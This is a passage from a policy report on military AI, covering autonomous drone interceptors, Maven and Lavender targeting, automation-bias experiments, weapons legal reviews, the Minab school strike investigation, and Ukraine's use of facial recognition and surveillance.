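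Another Ukrainian interceptor, the Octopus, is more autonomous. The Cipher Brief reports that it can detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack, which would make it an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop. The case for this autonomy is strong when many drones arrive together. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, which is too short for anyone to examine evidence. Interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

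Because a Shahed is uncrewed, the person supervising mainly has to make sure that the object really is an enemy drone. Mistakes in identification can still be fatal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the deaths partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Human failures also contributed, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, which made the crews, though present, more likely to accept what the system reported.

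More distrust of machines would not have prevented every such disaster. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

For interceptors, people can make the key decision before an attack begins. An air defence commander can set an area and hours in which no friendly or civilian aircraft will fly, and allow automatic fire only there and then. The operator then has the manageable task of stopping the system if such an aircraft enters.

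### Maven's first day in Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image recognition marks possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with yellow boxes, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a strike, and a user gives the order. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what had been possible before.

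The table divides the 86,400 seconds in a day by the reported number of targets to give the longest average time a team could spend on each. The 38-day figure comes from a White House count of more than 13,000 targets, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

| Period | Targets per day | One reviewing team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
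| First 38 days | about 340 | about 4 minutes | 42 minutes |

These are limits on capacity, and the real times may have been very different. Planners could have studied many of the first day's targets for months, as they can with any fixed site. Targets that appeared during the day would have received less time. The number of teams is not public either, but an earlier exercise gives a rough idea. In it, a US Army cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Twenty people working in pairs on 12-hour shifts would put five teams on duty at once. At the first day's tempo, each team would have about seven minutes per target.

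DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* covers a video in which Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI had cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true if the software speeds up data collection and leaves people time to decide. Drew Cukor, the first head of the Maven project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

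Software that removes most of the information gathering could therefore improve human judgment. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, including 3 of analysis, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to 7. In the same 100 minutes, a commander can now have an analyst study one target for 93 minutes or handle ten targets with 3 minutes of analysis each. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armies currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. That suggests they have used much of the saved time to handle more targets. Former officials also told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up.

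Some of the speed AI adds carries little risk of this kind. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes an American general who said AI had cut the time to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. The strike on a primary school in Minab happened on the first day of the war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced early versions of the technology there. The air campaign may have changed in other ways, so the increase doesn't prove that the software was responsible, but it does weaken the claim that faster analysis protects civilians.

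### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known accusation that human approval had become a formality concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that it had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to a summary of the report by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was male.

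At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites the magazine's figure of a 10 per cent error rate, which would make 100 of those names wrong. Checking the person's sex would not catch any of the men listed by mistake.

The army rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denies using AI that identifies terrorists and calls its information systems "merely tools for analysts". Analysts have orders to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army also called Lavender "simply a database", and judges the two accounts at least partly compatible. Officers under pressure can ignore an order to examine every target. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation said having a person review every AI-generated target was "not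 feasible at all".

Kahn and colleagues doubt the 20-second claim. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they think it more likely that commanders had chosen to accept low confidence before an attack. If so, the software's critics focused on the wrong human decision. Lowering the required confidence adds thousands of names to a list at once, and officers further down the chain of command can't fully undo that, however careful they are.

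Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Longer reviews would help little if reviewers saw only the same data. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems. Records of how long each review took and how often officers rejected a target would settle much of the dispute.

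### What experiments show about automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice from AI in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

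They did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI produces overconfidence in it.

These figures measure how often participants changed their answers, and a change is correct when the advice is correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the survey is weak evidence about trained analysts.

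Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

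Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably inflated because, based on the number of trials, it appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training made the difference, since cadets differ from civilians in many ways. The survey took them about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. Its design may also have protected them from being swayed by the advice, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing it, whereas in Delta the alert comes first.

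More reliable software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After hundreds of correct alerts, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

These invented numbers illustrate how much review can achieve. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 10 of those 50.

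| Case | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch a fifth | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A second, independent reviewer also catches a fifth | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| Reviewers catch half | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Software errs in 1 per cent of cases, nobody reviews | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the first case, 5 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong before human review, and about 4 per cent of those approved are still wrong. A ministry that answers every complaint about its software by saying that a human reviews the recommendations may be relying on a safeguard that removes few errors.

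### Making approval more than a formality

Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh professor who considers the human in the loop an illusion, told UNITED24 Media that it was "a nonsensical argument". His reasoning is based on incentives. Everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and both are right, but an operator who correctly disagrees changes nothing. Commanders notice a missed target, but no statistics record the civilians who survive because someone rejected an alert.

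This claim describes well what happens under pressure, but it is too sweeping in general. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in only about one trial in twelve. They had no commander demanding more targets, which suggests that armies can change some of the conditions that make human approval a formality.

The most direct measure is to cap the pace of strikes. If a proper check takes 10 minutes and a reviewer can concentrate on checks for six hours a day, that person can handle 36 targets. An army that wants to strike 1,000 targets a day then needs 28 reviewers, or 56 if two people check each target. A force that can carry out 1,000 strikes can easily spare that many people, so if it lacks time to review fixed targets, that is largely because of how it chooses to assign staff. The cap works less well at the Ukrainian front, where a vehicle may be under trees again in three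 minutes.

Second reviewers help only if they judge independently, so they should see the image without the first reviewer's verdict and preferably before the software's label. Asking the first reviewer to classify the object before the label appears would take even fewer resources and would follow the order used in the experiments. The Cipher Brief recommends giving reviewers the software's reasons and a confidence score. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, so an army should test these displays before relying on them.

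The Cipher Brief also suggests treating approval rates near 100 per cent as a warning, but the approval rate alone is a poor signal. In the illustration, perfect reviewers would approve 95 per cent of recommendations and weak ones 99 per cent, and with more accurate software the gap would almost vanish. Supervisors can get a clearer answer by slipping known mistakes, such as old footage of a tractor labelled "howitzer", into the stream of alerts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. The system must keep planted targets off the shared map even if a reviewer approves them, because otherwise a crew might attack the location shown.

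Neither of the two aircraft experiments tested second reviewers or planted errors, so the effect of these measures on targeting is uncertain. Planted errors do have an advantage relevant to Hoskins's objection, because they let a unit see when a reviewer was right to refuse. The unit could reward reviewers for catching them, whereas Ukraine's points programme gives crews nothing for calling off a doubtful attack.

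Training should cover how the operators' particular system fails. The cadets responded to information about how well an adviser had been tested, so operators should receive the test results for the software version they use, including the conditions in which it failed. Andreasen recommends exercises with decoys, outdated positions and conflicting labels.

Limits on where and how long a drone can fly matter more than any measure at the review stage if the drone may lose its link. The commander who sets those limits usually has minutes or hours to think, compared with 10 seconds for the pilot in the earlier example.

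## Reviewing legality and investigating wrongful strikes

Lawyers can set limits of this kind before a commander receives the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with conditions. For example, guidance software might be lawful against armoured vehicles in open country but unlawful in a street full of vans.

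### What a weapons review asks

The reviewer of any weapon checks whether a treaty bans it outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and whether its design causes needless suffering. The reviewer also checks whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and contain its effects. For a rifle, these checks are nearly the whole review, because the soldier who fires it judges each target.

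With an autonomous weapon system, software makes part of that judgement, so the reviewer must also ask how well the software distinguishes lawful targets from everything else in the places where the army expects to use it. A lawyer can't answer that from the maker's specification and needs tests that count wrong choices. The published criteria for Ukraine's September 2026 trial did not include such a count.

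States negotiated Article 36 in the 1970s, when most weapons did not change after they left the factory. Retraining a model on new footage can change how it classifies any object, including ones the developers did not have in mind. For example, a model retrained to find trucks under camouflage nets may start to mark farm trailers under tarpaulins.

Reviewing every version from scratch would overwhelm a wartime ministry. Ukraine codified about 190 models a month in the first eight months of 2026. If one in ten contained target recognition software and the makers updated each of these monthly, officials would have faced about 150 new versions a month by the end of August. A lawyer who spent five working days on each could review four a month, so the updates alone would occupy nearly 40 lawyers. Approvals would also come too late if a review took six weeks and the maker retrained every three,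 because the maker would have replaced the version twice by the time the lawyer approved it.

A workable rule would reserve full reviews for changes that could affect the legal answer:

| Change | Why the old approval may not hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New target class, such as infantry | Soldiers can surrender or be too badly hurt to fight | Full review |
| New terrain, such as villages instead of fields | More civilians, and objects the software has not met | Tests in that terrain, then new limits |
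| New model | It may make different mistakes | Comparison with the old version, and full review if it does worse on civilian objects |
| Less human confirmation | Software takes over a judgement a person used to make | Full review |
| A wrongful strike | The review may have relied on a false assumption | Suspension until someone has checked that assumption |

Routine retraining would need only a short comparison of the old and new versions on the ministry's withheld footage. If the old version marked 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets and the new one marks 25, a lawyer should review the new version before any unit installs it. The ministry would have to run the comparison itself, because a maker in a hurry has an incentive to call a change minor.

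### Does Ukraine conduct these reviews?

The Protocol binds Ukraine, but it is unclear whether the country reviews its AI-guided weapons. Defence Ministry Order No. 164, on implementing humanitarian law, dates from 2017, years before these drones. Geneva Call's booklet lists the order among its legal bases, but on weapons reviews it cites only Article 36 and names no Ukrainian office or procedure.

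The booklet recommends that each autonomous system undergo a legal review before combat use, along with technical certification and a check of its emergency shutdown. This is weaker than the treaty, which requires the legal review. The booklet also doesn't provide for a second review after an update.

Two of its four authors work in the legal department of the Unmanned Systems Forces, and the ministry's lawyers advised them. They would probably have known of any standing procedure for drones and had good reason to mention it, which suggests there was none in late 2025. However, Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and Ukraine may conduct some in secret.

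It would make sense to conduct a legal review when an AI module is registered, because one module may guide many kinds of drone. Like other rules tied to codification, this review would miss uncodified drones, and it would reverse part of the March 2026 reform.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A legal review judges how a weapon will probably behave, while an investigation has to establish what one weapon did. The Russian drone attack of 6 July 2026, which killed three people near a petrol station, is hard to investigate because nobody at the scene could question the crew, so Ukrainian specialists worked from the wreckage. Kramer (2026) reports their findings in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

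Besides the missing antennas, the findings concern the small commercial computer in each drone. The computer's manufacturer confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs of two other wrecks. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the July attack was unencrypted and contained terrain images that helped the drone navigate. They said it also contained code showing which types of object, such as propane tanks, the software was trained to recognise and attack.

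Some of these findings are more informative than others. A drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would also need no antenna, and it might carry a computer to compare the ground with stored images. The table compares that possibility with the officials' account.

| Finding | Expected if software chose the final target? | Expected if it only flew to coordinates? | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
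| No antenna or radio signal | Yes | Yes | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| Onboard computer | Yes | Possibly | The manufacturer, for two other drones |
| Stored terrain images | Yes | Possibly | Ukrainian officials |
| Trained target classes | Yes | No | Ukrainian officials |

Only the target classes clearly separate the two explanations, and the public has only the officials' word for those, because a photograph of a computer can't show what software was on it. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told Kramer that the computer "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The computer is good evidence of the drones' capabilities, but weaker evidence of what this one did. The missing antennas could also mean that the drone was controlled through an optical fibre, though that would have left a spool in the wreckage.

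The officials' account is still the most likely. Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar wrecks before July and dates the Russian tests in the city to May. Ukraine could strengthen its case by giving a foreign laboratory a copy of the computer's memory and keeping the original sealed.

Even if every finding is right, people chose the petrol station and left the software to choose an object there. A petrol station is normally civilian, and attacking it is lawful only if the station contributes to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Local air defence officers told Kramer that Russia had aimed these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as at recruitment centres. The main legal question is therefore about the people who sent the weapon there, and it would be the same if a pilot had flown the weapon.

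The code could help a prosecutor because its list of trained target classes records what the developers meant the drone to attack, whereas a pilot can claim to have mistaken a propane tank for something military. An investigator would also need the flight log, which could show whether the software had locked onto a propane tank before the drone hit the building.

### The school in Minab

A missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. O'Connor estimates that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are higher. People set and approved the target using American systems that included the Maven targeting software.

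Most accounts of the strike begin with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials who knew the Pentagon inquiry's findings. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts had noticed the change, but nobody updated the main targeting database. According to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye, officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, then set the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data.

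The sources disagree about whether software made this worse. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the fullest case for human error. Former officials said the compound would have been on a list compiled by analysts over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers, and reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

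By September, officials cited by Bloomberg were describing compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI as well as the old record. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also reports that the military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm and that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school.

These accounts can be reconciled. People let the record go out of date, and the strike might have happened without Maven, because the compound was probably already on the list. But a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day with fewer people checking for civilians is less likely to catch an old mistake. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. The September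 account deserves somewhat more weight than the March account because its sources knew the inquiry's findings, though the sources for both are anonymous.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that American forces intentionally targeted the school building and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). An intelligence error could still explain this, because officers can aim precisely at a building that they wrongly believe to be military. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which is a different charge from knowingly attacking children and is consistent with a failure to verify the target. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise argued that the use of outdated data did not make the strike a "blameless mistake".

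The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab school strike. Investigators from outside Central Command submitted their findings to it in April, and an official said the military then needed to examine failures that went back years, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been almost finished for months and that advisers to the defence secretary wanted it held until after the elections on 3 November. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November.

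Some remedies do not depend on the report. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest automatically checking target lists against public maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. Geneva Call notes that Ukraine's Delta system already contains a digital map of cultural heritage sites that planners can consult, and the ministry could add schools and hospitals to it. The map would need constant correction because armies use abandoned schools as barracks.

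### Does autonomy leave a responsibility gap?

Several people can be responsible for the same unlawful strike. According to Geneva Call, they include the operators who carry it out and the commanders who order or approve it, or who fail to act when they knew or should have known of it. Other personnel can be liable for assisting or for failing to report. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone.

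Developers are not on the list. A developer who knowingly built software to attack civilians could be an accomplice to a war crime, but a careless one would more likely face a contract claim than a criminal charge.

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that these rules can leave no one criminally responsible for an unlawful strike. A court can usually convict someone of a war crime only if that person intended the unlawful result, knew it would follow or, under some rules, recklessly accepted the risk. If a drone targets a civilian car without human input, its operator may not have intended the strike, its commander may have relied on good test results, and its developer may not have known about the mission.

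The argument fails where people knew enough. A commander who sends a weapon built to attack every vehicle into a busy village has launched an indiscriminate attack, even without choosing any particular car. The argument is stronger for rare errors that nobody could predict in a given attack. Suppose a weapon chooses the wrong target in 1 per cent of attacks. A commander who uses it once can reasonably expect it to work, but an official who approves it for 500 attacks should expect about five wrongful ones, with a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. Yet a criminal court is less likely to examine the official's approval than the commander's decision.

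Ordinary weapons pose a milder form of this problem, since an artillery shell can also land in the wrong place without anyone committing a crime. State responsibility covers many such cases if the state pays compensation and corrects the fault. But errors that no individual could reasonably have foreseen still go without criminal punishment.

People can also escape punishment when humans make every decision. The New York Times described strikes from a hidden Pentagon archive of the air war in the Middle East. In Mosul in 2017, an American aircraft hit a fleeing family's car that had been mistaken for a car bomb. In Ramadi in 2015, a "heavy object" that a man was dragging turned out to be a child. None of the deadly failures the newspaper listed led to a finding of wrongdoing. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the 2015 strike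 on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people and which Washington called a "tragic incident".

Responsibility for the Minab strike is spread over the analysts who noticed the school, those who maintained the database, the officers who set the coordinates, the reviewers, and whoever cut the civilian-harm staff. Each can blame someone else, as they could if an autonomous drone had made the strike. Autonomy makes this worse mainly because there is no pilot to ask what the screen showed. Investigators can learn what data the software was using only if somebody kept it.

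A ministry could narrow the accountability gap in advance by naming one person for each decision. An official would sign for the software version, a commander for the mission's area, hours and target classes, and the operator for the launch. This would stop each of them from claiming that the decision belonged to someone else, though it would not make anyone guilty of an unforeseeable error.

### What an investigator needs

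Geneva Call recommends that units log the date, place, objective, munition and result of each mission, record the legal reasons for the attack, and store video, telemetry and control commands. The list does not include the software version, which is a serious omission for an autonomous weapon.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the same software repeats the mistake, and which other units use it |
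| Mission limits | Which area, time and target classes the commander allowed |
| Sensor log | What the camera saw and how the software labelled it |
| Approvals | Who accepted which evidence, and when |
| Check after the strike | What the weapon hit, and who died |

An investigator who has the software version and the drone's last images can rerun the software and see whether it makes the same choice. Nobody can rerun a pilot's judgement, so a well-documented autonomous strike could be easier to investigate than a piloted one. Most of the records exist before launch and can stay at the base, but the sensor log may be lost with the drone.

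Storage is no obstacle. Ukraine uses about 200,000 FPV drones a month, and storing a 200-kilobyte image from each would take about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Secrecy is a better reason for keeping fewer records. Footage can reveal where a unit works, and the enemy could learn from a list of target classes what to disguise. Armies can see the risk in the Zaporizhzhia computer, which Ukrainian specialists could read only because Russia had not encrypted its contents. An army can protect its logs by encrypting them and keeping the key at home, but one that fears a leak may wipe the drone's memory instead.

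Governments also withhold records that could help convict their own soldiers, aid enemy propaganda or embarrass a minister before an election. A reasonable compromise is to give an outside investigator with security clearance all the records immediately, and to publish a short account after a fixed delay, stating the place, the number of dead, the cause and whether software helped to choose the target. Outsiders can rarely establish whether software was involved. Airwars found an exception in American strikes in Iraq after a deadly attack on a base in Jordan. Central Command's chief technology officer had publicly said that Project Maven's algorithms helped to identify the targets, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

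Outside groups can identify the dead without the government's help. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group spent months documenting the names and ages of those killed in Minab. But a record of the victims can't explain why an officer believed the school was a barracks.

### Ukraine's strikes with its own weapons

Ukraine has announced no investigation of a strike by its own AI-guided weapons. This may mean that no strike went wrong, that the military investigated some in secret, or that nobody investigated. The reported tests near Bakhmut and in occupied Crimea don't show which is true. Ukrainian investigators can't visit the Crimean sites, and few people under Russian occupation are free to report deaths to them. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

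The statute that governs Ukraine's armed forces already requires service members to report suspected violations, and Geneva Call adds that commanders should protect those who do. But a crew cannot report a wrongful strike if it never learns what its drone hit, so the requirement is of little use for flights without a video link.

Ukraine's work on the Russian wrecks shows that it has the skill to investigate, and for its own drones it would already have the code and the orders. The Crimea tests would be a manageable place to start, because Fedorov said the weapon never went into mass production. Investigators could rerun the software on any surviving images, compare its choices with satellite pictures of the sites, and ask the officers who approved the flights what they knew about civilians there.

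## Limiting wartime surveillance

Ukrainian investigators also use AI to identify people by their faces. Since March 2022 they have searched the database of Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, for dead soldiers, prisoners, suspected spies and missing children. In wartime, a false match can lead to an innocent person being jailed as a traitor. The software works just as well on Ukraine's own citizens in peacetime, so limits on its use will still matter after the war.

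### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview copies photographs from public websites without asking the people in them. When an officer uploads a picture, the software looks for the most similar faces and returns links to the pages where it found them, which often include a name. When the invasion began, the database already held more than two billion images from Russian social media.

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, offered Ukraine the service for free. Within a month, five government agencies had more than 200 accounts and had run over 5,000 searches, according to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database. *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, Bergengruen's article for Time, reports that by November 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the service and total searches had passed 350,000, or nearly 600 a day.

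Some of the results are hard to object to. The prosecutor's office for Crimea identified 198 children whom Russia had taken from Ukraine, as well as the people who adopted them. It also named more than 70 members of a militia that helped Russia occupy the peninsula.

Other uses have little to do with the emergency. *CEO of the American company Clearview AI, whose product identified invaders* (Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine, 2023) reports that border guards alone had identified more than 10,000 people. These included captured Ukrainians and people involved in taking children to Russia, but also people involved in criminal and administrative offences. An official of the State Bureau of Investigation told Bergengruen that the tool had helped to identify drug dealers and had become "an integral part of our work".

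The First Geneva Convention obliges Ukraine to record details that could identify enemy dead and to pass them on through an official bureau. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022), a summary of a Washington Post report, says Ukraine had scanned the faces of more than 8,600 dead Russians and gone beyond this duty by contacting 582 families directly, in some cases with a picture of the body. Analysts warned that this could harden the families' support for the war.

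Clearview mostly leaves each agency to monitor its own searches, judging by the safeguards Ton-That described in The Record's *At war with facial recognition*. The company checks that each user is a government official, and the user must enter a case number and a type of crime before each search. An administrator in each agency can see the searches and withdraw access. At the time of the interview, Clearview had not cut off any Ukrainian user, and Ton-That said it would cut off an agency only after "an egregious amount of abuse".

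### How often a match is wrong

Neither Ukraine nor Clearview has published a count of false matches from the war. Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that the software often recognised dead soldiers with closed eyes or partly burned faces. A Reuters report in the AI Incident Database cites research for the US Department of Energy which found that decomposition made face recognition less effective, but it also cites a 2021 conference paper with more promising results.

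Clearview advertises an accuracy of 99.85 per cent, but this can't be the accuracy of each comparison between two faces. With 40 billion images in the database, an error rate of 0.15 per cent per comparison would produce 60 million false matches in every search. The figure must come from a narrower test, and an officer at a checkpoint can't use it to judge how likely the name on the screen is to be wrong.

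That likelihood depends heavily on whom the officer is searching for. Suppose a camera system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 and scans a crowd of 100,000 that includes five real suspects. If it finds all five, it also flags about 100 innocent people, so about 95 per cent of its flags are wrong. In general, if the system wrongly flags a share *f* of *N* innocent people and finds all *s* suspects, the share of flags that are wrong is *fN*/(*fN* + *s*).

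| People checked | Real suspects | False flag rate | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of 100,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95% |
| Crowd of 100,000 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 67% |
| 1,000 people already under strong suspicion | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Software reliable enough to confirm a captured soldier's identity can be nearly useless for finding wanted people in a railway station crowd. Even a tenfold improvement would still leave two wrong flags for every right one. The mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same people, since a commuter who resembles a wanted saboteur will trigger the alarm every morning.

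A Clearview search compares one face with billions, which creates a slightly different risk. If the person in the picture has never appeared online, every face the software returns belongs to someone else, and the closest ones may look very similar.

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after software matched his driving licence photograph to footage of a robbery. They held him for 30 hours, according to Screenshot Media's *Ukraine begins using Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology against Russia*, and prosecutors later dropped the case. A Ukrainian misidentified in the same way could be suspected of treason in a town where the witnesses have fled. Ton-That told The Record that Clearview AI wanted to prevent soldiers from detaining someone as a "Russian traitor" because of a bad match.

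### Cameras, intercepted messages and Palantir

City cameras film crowds like the one in the example every day. Ukrainian cities began installing them years before the full-scale invasion. CEDEM's *Cameras with facial recognition on city streets. Is it legal?* (2021), an article by a Ukrainian legal and media policy group, counted 195 cameras capable of face recognition in 52 Kyiv metro stations. A data centre kept the images for a month. In Lviv the police and the security service used 450 videos to look for people and succeeded in 18 cases, or 4 per cent. This result weakens the claim that the system is indispensable, but it is not an error rate, because some of the other people may never have passed a camera.

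The interior ministry has since been connecting local camera systems. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s interior ministry integrates 8,000 CCTV cameras into surveillance network* reports a plan to include all 50,000 installed cameras, more than 7,000 of which have AI. The minister says the footage helps to solve war crimes. A single platform would also let anyone with access follow a person from one city to the next. Misuse has already been alleged in Kyiv, where Ukrinform reports that the acting head of Informatyka, the municipal company that runs the city's cameras, has faced charges of breaching video surveillance systems without authorisation.

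Software can search speech as well as faces. In April 2022 Wired reported that Primer, an American company, had adapted its software to transcribe, translate and search intercepted Russian radio traffic, much of which was unencrypted. Listening to an enemy army's radios raises few privacy questions, but intercepting mobile calls raises more, because soldiers and civilians near the front may use the same networks. A system that collects calls in bulk would then collect civilians' calls along with soldiers'.

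Palantir, the American company behind the Maven targeting software, also makes Gotham, a platform that can combine satellite images with bank transactions and social media and find links between people. The Insider reports that Palantir's Ukrainian clients include the ministries of defence, economy, education and digital transformation. Its early projects there included demining and getting children back into classrooms. Ukraine's public accounts of the civilian projects don't describe that kind of profiling, but without a rule separating the two uses, data the state collected to reopen a school could later help it map somebody's acquaintances. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a similar tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

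### What martial law does not suspend

The presidential decree that introduced martial law in Ukraine on 24 February 2022 permits temporary limits on several constitutional rights, including the privacy of the home, correspondence and personal life. Ukraine also notified the Council of Europe that it was departing from parts of the European Convention on Human Rights, including Article 8, which protects private life. The Convention allows this in war, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. *Facial Recognition Technologies and Ukraine* (Liudva, 2023), a law thesis at the Central European University, concludes that surveillance must still be necessary and proportionate.

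The European Court of Human Rights has set minimum standards for laws on secret surveillance. Such a law should state which activities can justify surveillance, whom the authorities may watch and for how long, how they store and examine the data, and when they must erase them. People also need an effective way to complain. The court accepts bulk interception in principle if an independent body authorises it. Liudva contrasts two cases on police photographs. The court found a violation where British police could keep a man's custody picture indefinitely, but none where German police kept one for five years.

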